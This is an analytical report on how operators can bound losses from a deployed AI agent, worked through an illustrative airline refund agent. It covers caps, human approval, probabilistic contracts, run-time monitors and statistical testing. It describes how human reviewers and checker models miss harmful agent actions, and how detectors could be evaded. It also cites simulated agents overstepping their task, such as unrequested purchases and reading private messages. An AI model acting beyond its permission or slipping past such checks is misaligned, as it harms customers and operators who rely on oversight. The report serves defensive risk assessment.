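| Class | Can anyone undo it? | Suggested policy | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes | Act alone | Look up a booking |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | Add an internal note |
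| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Cancel a trip while the seat is still free |
| R3 | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Lock a customer's account |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | Send a passport number to a stranger |

An agent can undo a change exactly only if the system recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Undo can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's work whenever the colleague had edited the file after the copy was saved. Similarly, restoring yesterday's copy of a booking would erase the seat that the customer chose this morning.

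Refunds are hard to classify. *CoAgent* (2026) lists payments among the few operations that cannot be reversed at all. An airline that can charge the card again might classify an overpayment as R2, but the customer could dispute the charge or close the card.

A delay avoids this problem. If the airline holds each refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel a wrong one without having to recover any money. But unlike a cap, a delay limits the loss only if someone notices the error in time. Staff would probably spot a refund to a whole group, but an extra $60 on an ordinary booking could go unnoticed for weeks.

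### Approval above a threshold

The airline could also require a person to approve any refund over $1,000. The agent that refunded a whole group when one passenger cancelled would then have needed permission. Code can apply a money threshold exactly, whereas people disagree about which actions are "risky". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions.

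A threshold on single payments misses harm that builds up over several. An agent could give one customer ten compensation payments of $900 without asking anyone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions individually can't detect permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result. The threshold therefore has to apply to the customer's running total as well.

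The threshold limits only what the agent can spend without approval. Spending above it depends on the reviewer, and reviewers often approve actions they should block. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those seven on average. Twelve of the 34 allowed a $12 insurance purchase they hadn't requested, and 12 let the assistant read private messages.

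Other participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They blocked less, about 40%, mainly because they usually chose "ask" and then approved the request. None of the participants worked in software and nothing real was at stake, so trained airline staff might do better.

Experience with real agents also suggests caution. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a secondary source, describes a more direct test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89%, but Anthropic was promoting that classifier as a replacement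 for the prompts.

### Losses without a price

A cap in dollars works for losses that have a price. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE* (short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency), separate these from losses that have only a degree of severity. A mistaken refund has a defensible price, but a serious clinical error or a disclosure of sensitive personal data does not. For each priced failure k, they multiply its probability pₖ by its loss Lₖ and add the results to the running costs:

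cost per request = model use + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ

An operator can weigh this cost against the system's benefits. The sum excludes failures with no assigned cost. Each of those has a maximum probability instead (pₖ ≤ εₖ), and no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding that limit.

If the airline's agent sends one customer's passport number to another customer, the disclosure can't be undone, and a limit of one disclosure a day would still permit it. Removing the model's access to the number works better, because a model that receives only "valid" or "expired" from the passport tool can't repeat it. Restricting where the agent can send data is weaker, because any permitted network connection can leak whatever the agent can read, as Anthropic warns in its product documentation.

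Wrong medical instructions are harder to prevent. If a customer asks whether she can fly a week after surgery and the agent says yes, the reply itself can harm her, and there is no tool call to block. The airline could send medical questions to a person, but a program would have to recognize them and would miss some.

A cap can also miss harms that are small for each person. Suppose the agent wrongly tells customers that the $60 fee is a government charge, and 200 customers a day drop a dispute they would have won. Together they lose $12,000 a day, but the refund total falls, so the daily limit, which protects only the airline's money, doesn't catch the loss. Abbas and colleagues argue that Lₖ should include the damage to everyone affected. They also want each probability limit to hold for every affected group, since a low average could hide frequent failures among, say, customers who write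 in a less common language. They add that operators shouldn't set the limits alone, because operators benefit from loose ones.

Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it doesn't show that anyone can keep pₖ below εₖ. If a failure is unpriced, the airline needs to know how often the model errs, which caps otherwise make unnecessary, unless it can remove the capability altogether.

### What caps cost in usefulness

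One objection is that an agent too restricted to do harm is also too restricted to be useful. Abbas and colleagues suggest that in high-volume customer support, an assistant might draft a refund explanation but not issue the refund without a separate check. If staff did that check, they would have to review all 1,200 of the airline's daily refunds.

Requiring approval for every change causes many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that a rule requiring approval for every write would have interrupted them 1,895 times. Only 118 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a prompt. At the same rate, the airline would face about 15,700 approvals a day. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action, so these approvals would take 34 hours of work a day. The participants still missed two fifths of the overreach. Requiring approval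 only for high-severity actions would have reduced the interruptions to 1,087. But in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, the narrower rule would have paused the harmful action in only nine, compared with 18 under the broader rule.

Budgets also block useful work. Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, and the agent completed 22 before the software refused the rest. At the average cost per task, the cap could have covered about 27. The software stopped about five tasks early because it reserved the worst-case cost before each call.

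Fixed boundaries can reduce how often an agent needs approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that restricting which files and networks its programming agent could access cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. The company also says business customers who let a classifier handle approvals complete about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose the setting themselves and may differ in other ways.

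On a normal day, refunds total $420,000, which is below the airline's $500,000 limit. If a storm doubled them to $840,000, the limit would block $340,000 in valid claims. Someone would need the authority to raise the limit, and the bound on losses would then depend on how well the airline controlled that authority.

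## Probabilistic contracts and how guarantees combine

For failures that a cap on payments can't limit, such as disclosing a passport number, the airline needs a limit on the probability. It could write one as a probabilistic contract, which promises that the agent will keep to its terms with at least a stated probability. If several promises each cover part of the system, the airline also has to work out what they guarantee together. (Its figures are still illustrative.)

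### What a probabilistic contract promises

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds a contract from four components:

| Component | What it fixes | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions (P) | What must hold before the agent starts | The customer's identity is confirmed |
| Invariants (I) | What must hold in every state | Hard: no reply contains another customer's data. Soft: the tone stays professional |
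| Governance (G) | What must hold for every action | Hard: no refund exceeds the price paid less the fee. Soft: the agent stays within its token budget |
| Recovery (R) | What to do after a soft violation | Prompt the model again and name the broken rule |

A single violation of a hard rule breaks the contract. A violation of a soft rule is acceptable if the agent returns to compliance quickly enough. Three numbers make this precise. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of a given length if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

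- with probability at least p, it meets every hard rule at every step; and
- with probability at least p, every time the share of soft rules it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the airline sets p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, and has ten soft rules. The agent may then break one soft rule at any time, and if it breaks two at once, it has three steps to recover. If each request is one session, the contract also allows a broken hard rule in up to 100 of the 10,000 daily requests.

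This is close to a bounded-risk claim, since it names the failure, the unit of exposure and the limit. The airline would still have to add the operating distribution and the confidence level.

Bhardwaj uses a calculation to show the value of recovery. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it completes 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations in time, the probability of an unrepaired violation at any one step is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The probability of at least one unrepaired violation in 100 steps is then at most 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, so at least 95% of sessions have none.

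The two percentages describe different events. Even with recovery, the agent gets through only 36.6% of sessions without a violation. That may be acceptable for a lapse in tone, because the agent can apologize in its next message. Recovery doesn't help with a hard rule such as the refund limit, because the money is already gone.

### The formula for drift

Bhardwaj's main theorem concerns drift, the gradual movement of an agent away from its contract during a session. (Changes caused by a model update are a separate problem.) The drift score D runs from 0 to 1 and combines the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and the mix in a set of compliant sessions. If the airline's agent stopped looking up fare rules, for example, that difference could rise before it got any refund wrong.

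The theorem assumes that drift follows this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength with which the contract pulls it back, and σ is the size of the random shocks dW. The pull grows with the drift, so the two forces balance when α = γD. The long-run average is therefore

D* = α/γ

Suppose α is 0.05 per turn and γ is 0.5. When drift is 0.04, the upward push is 0.05 and the downward pull is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so drift tends to rise. When drift is 0.20, the pull is 0.10, so drift tends to fall. Drift settles around α/γ = 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. Doubling γ would halve that to 0.05.

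The theorem also limits how likely drift is to depart far from its average. Once drift has settled, the probability that it exceeds D* by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). If σ is 0.05, the probability that drift exceeds 0.25 is at most exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

The mathematics is standard and the theorem follows from the equation. One of its conclusions is empty, though. Bhardwaj emphasizes that D* stays below 1 if γ exceeds α, but the score can't exceed 1 anyway. The other conclusions apply to a real agent only if the equation describes that agent, and the paper's own experiments give mixed evidence on this:

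| Premise | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Drift follows the equation, with constant α, γ and σ | The fitted curves explained 49–75% of the variation, but the results don't state α or γ |
| Agents drift upward by themselves | The study calculated no drift scores for agents without contracts |
| Recovery pulls drift down | Average drift was the same with recovery switched off |
| Drift has settled around its long-run average | In 12-turn sessions, drift was stable at first and then rose in the second half |

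The third finding is the most damaging. If γ represents the strength of recovery, removing recovery should increase drift. Yet for each of the four models tested, average drift was identical to three decimal places across all five versions of the contract, including one with no recovery and one with no rules at all. GPT-5.2's average, for example, was always 0.084. Bhardwaj takes this as evidence that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. But the paper describes these as separate sessions with randomly varying replies, so such close agreement would be surprising, especially since broken rules are supposed to count toward the score.

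The fourth finding also fits the equation poorly. Drift that starts below its long-run average should rise more and more slowly as it approaches that average, but GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then reached 0.169 by the twelfth.

The abstract nonetheless states that contracts bound drift to D* < 0.27. That figure matches the highest drift in the 12-turn sessions, 0.264. The paper doesn't derive it from α/γ, so drift could have exceeded 0.27 on a thirteenth turn.

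### What the 1,980 sessions measured

The experiments consisted of 1,980 sessions with seven models from six companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agents gave financial advice on ten tasks. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the seven models tested, judged whether each reply met 12 rules.

In the main comparison, agents with contracts met between 88% and 100% of the hard rules, depending on the model. These percentages are the average share of rules met, so they don't estimate p, the probability that a session contains no hard violation. Mistral Large 3 met 88.2% of the hard rules and averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn session. If those violations were spread evenly across sessions, every session would have broken the contract and p would be zero. The paper doesn't report the share of sessions without a hard violation.

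GPT-5.2 had no hard violations in its 30 contracted sessions, but with so few sessions, the true violation rate could still be almost one in ten at 95% confidence.

The contracts also made little difference to hard compliance, which averaged 97.3% with them and 96.1% without. One reason may be that the software, unlike the run-time monitors described earlier, didn't block hard violations. It put the rules in the prompt, logged hard violations, and had the agent reply again only when it broke a soft rule.

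Among the four models that ran 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from 100% of soft violations, Llama 3.3 70B from 50% and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. In a separate experiment with six-turn sessions, all four recovered every time, so the recovery rate seems to depend heavily on conditions. GPT-5.2 still averaged about six soft violations per six-turn session, which suggests that its corrections didn't last.

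Agents with contracts broke 5.2–6.8 soft rules per session, compared with 0.3 or fewer for agents without them. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, in which the contract reveals violations that were always present. But the study also replayed the sessions without contracts through the same evaluator, which should have found any such violations. Either the contracts made the agents behave worse or the evaluation treated the two groups differently, and the results don't show which.

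The benchmark that accompanies the paper consists of 200 scripted traces, each of which already states the facts that the rules refer to, such as whether a reply contains personal data. The software detected every violation. This result shows that the software applies its own rules consistently, but it does not provide an independent check, and Bhardwaj acknowledges the circularity. He is the sole author, works at the consulting company Accenture and has a patent pending on the method, so replication by another team would be especially valuable.

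The definition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction doesn't depend on any of these results, and the airline could use the definition to state its requirements. To claim that its agent meets a particular p, the airline would need to count whole sessions with and without a hard violation.

### Whether errors grow linearly

Besides drifting, an agent can deteriorate during a task when an early mistake causes later ones. For example, the wrong booking number can lead to the wrong fare and then to the wrong refund. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that such errors grow only linearly with the number of tool calls, not exponentially.

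They give each response a distortion score Δ between 0 and 1. It combines the share of facts that are missing or wrong with a numerical measure of how far the response's meaning is from the correct facts. The total distortion after T tool calls is

D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

To limit this total, they consider how a perfect forecaster would predict it. The forecast starts at the expected total before the first call, is updated after each response, and equals the actual total after the last one. The updates average zero because the forecast already includes any change the forecaster could predict. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

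If no single response can move the forecast by more than c, a standard result called the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies:

P(total exceeds its expected value by δ or more) ≤ exp(−δ² / (2Tc²))

For a fixed probability, the margin δ then grows with the square root of T. Four times as many calls only double it.

The linear part of the claim follows from the scoring. If each response scores at most 1, then 100 responses score at most 100, whatever the agent does. The total would also grow linearly for an agent that identifies the wrong customer in its first call and gets everything wrong after that. It would grow linearly for an agent that makes no mistakes too, because two sentences that state the same facts in different words can differ in measured meaning, as Fan and colleagues show. If each correct response scored 0.1 for its wording, the total would reach 10 after 100 calls.

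The square-root margin is valid under two assumptions about how errors spread. Small changes in the input must cause only small changes in the response. The influence of each response must also fade by a constant factor at every step, fast enough to outweigh the number of later queries it affects. Such fading is plausible for a research assistant that checks each claim against a new source, but it doesn't happen when the airline's agent cancels the wrong trip, because the cancellation affects every later step as much as the first.

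The margin is also wide. Even with c = 1, its smallest value in this analysis, the 95% margin for 100 calls is √(2 × 100 × ln 20), or 24.5. If the expected distortion is 10, the theorem allows a total of up to 34.5. For the six calls in the airline's refund trace, the margin is 6.0, which is the highest total possible, so the theorem does not rule out any possible total.

Fan and colleagues tested three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters each and found that distortion grew roughly linearly and stayed within the predicted margins. They recommend checking against authoritative data about every nine steps. The airline could do the same by having the agent reread the booking before it pays, but the score would still not limit the loss, because it isn't measured in money.

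### Three checks that each miss 1%

An operator who doubts one safeguard will often add more. Suppose the airline uses three language models to judge whether a customer really asked for compensation, and any one of them can block the payment. Each misses 1% of improper payments. The probability that an improper payment gets past all three depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| How the misses overlap | All three miss | At least one misses |
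|---|---|---|
| No two checks ever miss the same payment | 0 | 3% |
| The misses are independent | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| All three miss the same payments | 1% | 1% |

If an agent proposes 100 improper payments a day and each of three checks misses 1% of them, about one payment gets through every 27 years when the misses are independent. With the same miss rates, one gets through every day if all three checks miss the same payments, so the second and third checks add nothing.

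Even a small overlap in the models' misses removes most of the benefit. Suppose one tenth of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as a phrase that all three misread as a request for compensation. That cause alone lets 0.1% of improper payments past all three checks, 1,000 times the rate if the misses were independent. Three models trained on similar text may well share such mistakes, so the airline can't assume independence just because it bought them from different companies.

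The last column of the table shows the opposite trend. The probability that at least one check fails decreases when failures tend to occur together, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. This probability matters when every part of a system has to work, as in a chain of agents that each depend on the one before.

Bhardwaj considers a chain of five agents that each satisfy their contract with probability 0.95. Each of the four handoffs between them succeeds with probability 0.98. If the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

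0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714

The airline can add up the failure probabilities without assuming independence. Five agents at 5% and four handoffs at 2% total 33%, so the chain succeeds at least 67% of the time however the failures overlap. That is only slightly below the 71.4% calculated by assuming independence. The assumption therefore has little effect on the guarantee for a chain, compared with a factor of 10,000 for three redundant checks.

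Bhardwaj warns that the 71.4% may be too optimistic if the agents share a model. But the estimate is conservative for agents that tend to fail together, as Bhardwaj correctly notes in an appendix to the same paper.

### Three layers and the independence claim

A position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposes to combine contracts in this way for an entire agent. Their example is a robot in a care home that a caregiver tells to visit three residents and bring water if needed. Its plan passes through three layers:

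- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies before the robot observes anything.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is in progress.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

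Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. Their argument is hard to refute, since they count a single component that makes the three checks in order as three layers with hidden boundaries. The argument is also less relevant to the airline, whose agent has no physical movements to control.

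The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If each holds with probability 0.99, adding the failures shows that the system is safe with probability at least 0.97, regardless of how they overlap. The exact probability is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. This formula doesn't assume independence either, because the second and third factors allow for what happened earlier.

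The paper gives another formula, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the lower limit of 0.97. This produces an upper limit, although it is meant to improve the lower one. If the three 1% failures always coincide, the formula gives 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.00, so an operator who used it as a guarantee would certify the system as perfect when it is safe only 99% of the time.

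Bensalem and colleagues say that when layers tend to fail together, assuming independence overestimates the "joint failure probability", so the resulting bounds are valid but too pessimistic. This is correct if joint failure means that at least one layer fails. For three layers that each fail 1% of the time, independence gives 2.97% and complete overlap gives 1%. If joint failure means that all the layers fail, assuming independence underestimates the probability, giving 0.0001% when the true value could be 1%.

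The first meaning fits their architecture, because each layer guards against a different danger and a single failure makes the robot unsafe. The claim would mislead an operator who used three layers as backups for one another. The airline's three compensation checks are backups, so it is dangerous to assume they are independent.

The paper acknowledges a more basic problem. Its formulas need the probability that each layer works, the probability that layers fail together, and the probability that each layer works given that earlier ones did, but "None of these is analytically available for LLM agents". An appendix describes the formulas as a target for certification and says they can't yet certify a deployed system.

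They give three reasons. First, each step of a trace depends on earlier steps, which violates the independence that standard estimation methods assume. Second, uncertainty in the separate estimates accumulates when an operator combines them. Third, several layers may run on one model, so a single weakness could affect them all. The first problem is less serious if the airline treats each complete request as one trial, but it would then be testing the whole system and would have less need for the formulas.

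### Bounding risk without assuming independence

The run-time monitors described earlier need yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a message contains confidential information, but detectors usually give probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a monitor turns each probability into a yes or no too early.

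In one example, an agent is about to send text that draws on two earlier messages to an outside service. A detector assigns a probability of 0.45 that the first message refers to confidential company information and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.50 treats both as harmless and allows the transfer. Yet the probability that at least one is confidential may be well above 0.50.

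The two probabilities don't determine the combined one, because that depends on how often both messages are confidential. There are four possible combinations, and the monitor can assign them any probabilities that agree with the detector:

| First message confidential | Second message confidential | If independent | Highest risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.25 |
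| Yes | No | 0.3375 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.1375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.4125 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| **At least one confidential** | | **0.5875** | **0.70** | **0.45** |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 0.45, and the first and third add up to 0.25. The risk is highest when the messages are never both confidential, and it then equals the sum of the two probabilities. A monitor that blocks whenever this sum exceeds the threshold requires no assumption about how the probabilities are related.

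Solko-Breslin and colleagues extend this calculation to a whole trace:

1. An engineer sets limits on the probability of each uncertain fact. For a tool that removes personal data, the limit comes from the number of failures in a set of test cases.
2. Logical rules describe how each tool call passes risk on. If the agent copies a file, for example, the copy is as sensitive as the original.
3. An optimization program considers every way of assigning probabilities to the combinations of facts, and finds the assignment that makes a policy violation most likely.
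4. The monitor compares the result with a threshold and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

The third step quickly becomes too slow, because 30 uncertain facts have over a billion combinations. The researchers use an approximation that tracks facts only individually and in pairs. They prove that its answer is never lower than the true maximum, so if the approximate risk is below the threshold, the true risk must be too.

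They tested the method on benchmarks for agents that use the command line or call tools, and report a better balance between security and completed work than earlier methods. To maintain the guarantee, the monitor can still block actions whose true risk is below the threshold. In the example above, it blocks the transfer at a threshold of 0.50 even if the true risk is 0.45.

The worst-case bound tends to overestimate risk more as the trace gets longer. Suppose a reply draws on ten messages, each with a 6% chance of being confidential. The risk that at least one is confidential could be as high as 60%, so the monitor blocks the reply. If the messages were independent, the risk would be 46% and the monitor could allow it. If they were either all confidential or all not, the risk would be 6%. An engineer who knows how the facts are related can add that information to get a lower figure, but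 the guarantee then depends on the information being correct.

The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this could hold if the inputs come from trusted sources or the detector resists manipulation, but they leave checking it to others. This is a strong assumption for the airline, since any customer can write to its agent. A detector that misses 1% of passport numbers in ordinary messages might miss all of them when a customer asks the agent to spell out the digits as words.

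The airline has to combine confidence levels as well as probabilities. If it tests ten tools and sets a 95% confidence limit for each, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten without assuming independence, the airline would need 99.5% confidence in each, which takes more trials per tool.

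## What testing can establish about rare failures

The airline can combine guarantees only if it has a failure probability for each part of its system, and it has to get those probabilities from trials. What the trials can establish depends first on how it chooses the requests. (The airline's figures are still illustrative.)

### Hunting for faults and sampling normal use

In a fault-finding test, testers try to make the agent fail by writing awkward requests, breaking tools and following up anything suspicious. In an operational test, they draw requests at random from the operating distribution and count the failures.

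Only the operational test estimates a failure probability. Suppose a quarter of the airline's fault-finding tests involve group bookings, because staff suspect trouble there, and the agent fails 8% of those tests and no others. It then fails 2% of all the tests, a figure that depends on the testers' choices as much as on the agent. If group bookings make up 1% of real requests, the failure rate in use will be 0.08%, or eight failures a day.

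A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate either, because more skilled testers might have found one within an hour. But searching for faults improves an agent faster than operational testing does. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests takes ten days on average to appear in the airline's traffic, while a tester who suspects it may be able to trigger it in minutes. It therefore makes sense to find and fix faults first, then stop changing the agent and run the operational test.

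### Using contracts to judge each trace

Either kind of test needs an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides if a result is correct. Comparing each trace with a model answer would reject many good ones, since the agent may reasonably look things up in a different order. Contracts avoid this problem because they state what every acceptable trace must satisfy. A test of the airline's refund contracts could work like this:

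1. A generator fills a template with a fare, a fee, a booking history and a customer's wording. It records the random seed so that testers can recreate the case.
2. The test software runs the agent on a copy of the airline's systems and injects a fault, such as a time-out after a payment has gone through.
3. It records the trace and checks every contract. If the agent pays again, two refunds exist where the contract allows one, and the test fails.
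4. It saves the seed, the fault and the tools' results, so that programmers can replay the failure after fixing it.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a general version of this procedure. Some of its contracts apply to a single step, such as a rule that an agent may call only permitted tools. Others apply to the whole trace, such as a rule that the agent must keep making progress until it stops. For injected faults, the framework adds a containment contract, which requires the agent to detect the fault within w steps, take corrective action within another w′ steps, and still finish with a reply that satisfies the other contracts. After the time-out, the airline's agent could do this by querying the payment service before retrying.

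The framework treats fault-finding as a search for the smallest disturbance that breaks a contract. The size of a disturbance depends on how much text it changes, how many tool faults it triggers and how badly it distorts the data. Testers set a size limit, and a program searches for failures within it. The limit excludes far-fetched combinations, but size does not measure probability, since a time-out counts the same whether it happens every hour or once a year.

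Paduraru and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for ordinary runs, injected faults and disturbances found by search. Even the ordinary runs wouldn't give the airline its failure rate directly, because they suggest testing a fixed number of tasks in each category. The airline would first have to weight each category's failure rate by that category's share of real requests. Paduraru and colleagues describe the method but leave the experiments to later work.

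*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a narrower version of the idea. Its 33 tasks test whether an agent can use an item returned by a tool, such as a download link or a login token, unaltered and before it expires. The airline's equivalent might be a refund authorization code that is valid for ten minutes. A simulated clock controls expiry, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) reveals any altered character. Scoring uses only the server's log, so an agent can't pass by claiming that it succeeded. The benchmark also reproduces five ways ordinary software corrupts such items, such as cutting off a long link or reordering its parts. It includes only tasks that a reference program could complete with all ten random seeds, so none is impossible.

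Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 38 models, succeeding in 77.8% of its 99 runs. The study didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The results suggest a practical fix, which is to have ordinary code store the link and give the model only a short label for it. They aren't an estimate of how often an agent will fail in use, because 24 of the 33 tasks combined a time limit with exact copying, and Wang and colleagues didn't sample the tasks from any company's traffic.

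### How many clean trials a limit needs

In an operational test, the simplest useful result is a run of trials with no failures. Suppose each request fails with probability p, independently of the others. One request succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n requests all succeed with probability

(1 − p)^n

Suppose the airline wants to claim that p is below 1 in 1,000. If p were exactly 1 in 1,000, the agent would complete 100 trials without a failure 90% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence. It would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, and a worse agent would do so even less often. Observing no failures in 2,995 trials therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence.

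In general, the airline needs the smallest n for which (1 − L)^n is at most 0.05, where L is the limit it wants to claim. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L)

For small limits, this is roughly 3/L. The table's last column converts the trials to days of the airline's traffic, at 10,000 requests a day.

| Limit on failure probability | Clean trials needed | Days of traffic |
|---|---|---|
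| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 300 |

These limits are per request. A limit per refund takes longer to establish because the agent pays only 1,200 refunds a day. The airline would need 25 days to show that fewer than 1 refund in 10,000 is wrong, and almost seven years for 1 in a million.

The oracle must also catch every failure. If it detects only three quarters of overpayments, 2,995 clean trials limit the rate of detected overpayments to 1 in 1,000, and the limit for all overpayments rises to 1 in 750. The trials put no limit on failures that the contracts don't describe.

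Fault injection can shorten an operational test if the airline knows how often a fault occurs. Suppose the payment service times out in 0.2% of requests, or 20 a day. The airline would have to wait 150 days to observe 2,995 time-outs, but its test software can produce one in every trial. If the agent doesn't fail in any of 2,995 such trials, the airline can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails after at most 0.1% of time-outs. Failures after time-outs would then affect at most 0.002 × 0.001 of all requests, or two per million. This limit holds only if the injected time-outs resemble real ones, and the airline still needs a separate limit on failures in requests that don't time out.

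### What one failure does

If one of the 2,995 trials fails, the 95% limit rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%. A test that allows one failure needs 4,742 trials to support the original limit of 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in a million, it needs about 4.74 million trials, or 474 days of traffic.

The airline has to choose between these tests in advance. Suppose it plans a zero-failure test, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742 trials. An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The airline can therefore no longer claim 95% confidence.

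Many good agents will fail a zero-failure test too. An agent that fails once in 2,000 requests fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 requests.

If programmers fix the fault that caused the failure, they must start counting again, because the fix could have broken something else.

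### Test time and the life of a model version

A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes three days of traffic to establish, so the airline could do it for every new version of its agent. A limit of 1 in a million takes 300 days, which is long compared with the time between model releases. Wang and colleagues tested several generations of GPT-5, and their references date GPT-5.1 to November 2025 and GPT-5.5 to April 2026, with other versions in between. A 300-day test begun when GPT-5.1 came out would finish around September 2026, about five months after the release of GPT-5.5.

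When a new version is released, the airline can keep using the old one for as long as the provider offers it, though it would miss any improvements. The new version may also be worse. GPT-5.1 passed 48% of the ContractBench runs, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

The airline could save time by running simulated requests in parallel. On similar airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.32 a task without extra safeguards. At that price, three million trials would cost almost $1 million and 30,000 would cost less than $10,000. Simulation also avoids exposing customers to the failures the test is meant to detect. But the results apply to real customers only if simulated customers write messages like theirs and the simulated tools fail in ways similar to the real ones.

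### Why extreme reliability is out of reach

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Ten thousand copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

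They then asked whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating from earlier repairs. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rates as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.077% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair reduced it by roughly three quarters. If the flight system processes ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the program would reach after 23 repairs if it stayed on the curve. But engineers have to find each bug before they can remove it, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

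Butler and Finelli acknowledge that engineers could test even this extreme requirement in about 1.3 years if the system received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They set this case aside because aircraft software handles many inputs a second, and judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. The airline's agent falls between these two cases. Its trials can run in parallel, but testing a limit of one failure in a billion requests would take 820 years of traffic or roughly $1 billion of simulated trials.

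Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They argued that testing, reliability growth, redundant designs and good engineering practice each support only limited claims. Combining them supports stronger claims, but for some real applications these are still several orders of magnitude short of the required reliability. An operator must then deploy the system with limited confidence, accept a weaker requirement or not deploy it.

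In their 2011 review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini say that this message still holds nearly 20 years later. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10 million demands, and a proposed newer design on at most 1 in a billion. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator and the oracle could be trusted. Similarly, running ten times as many simulated requests for the airline doesn't help if the oracle misses every misleading explanation.

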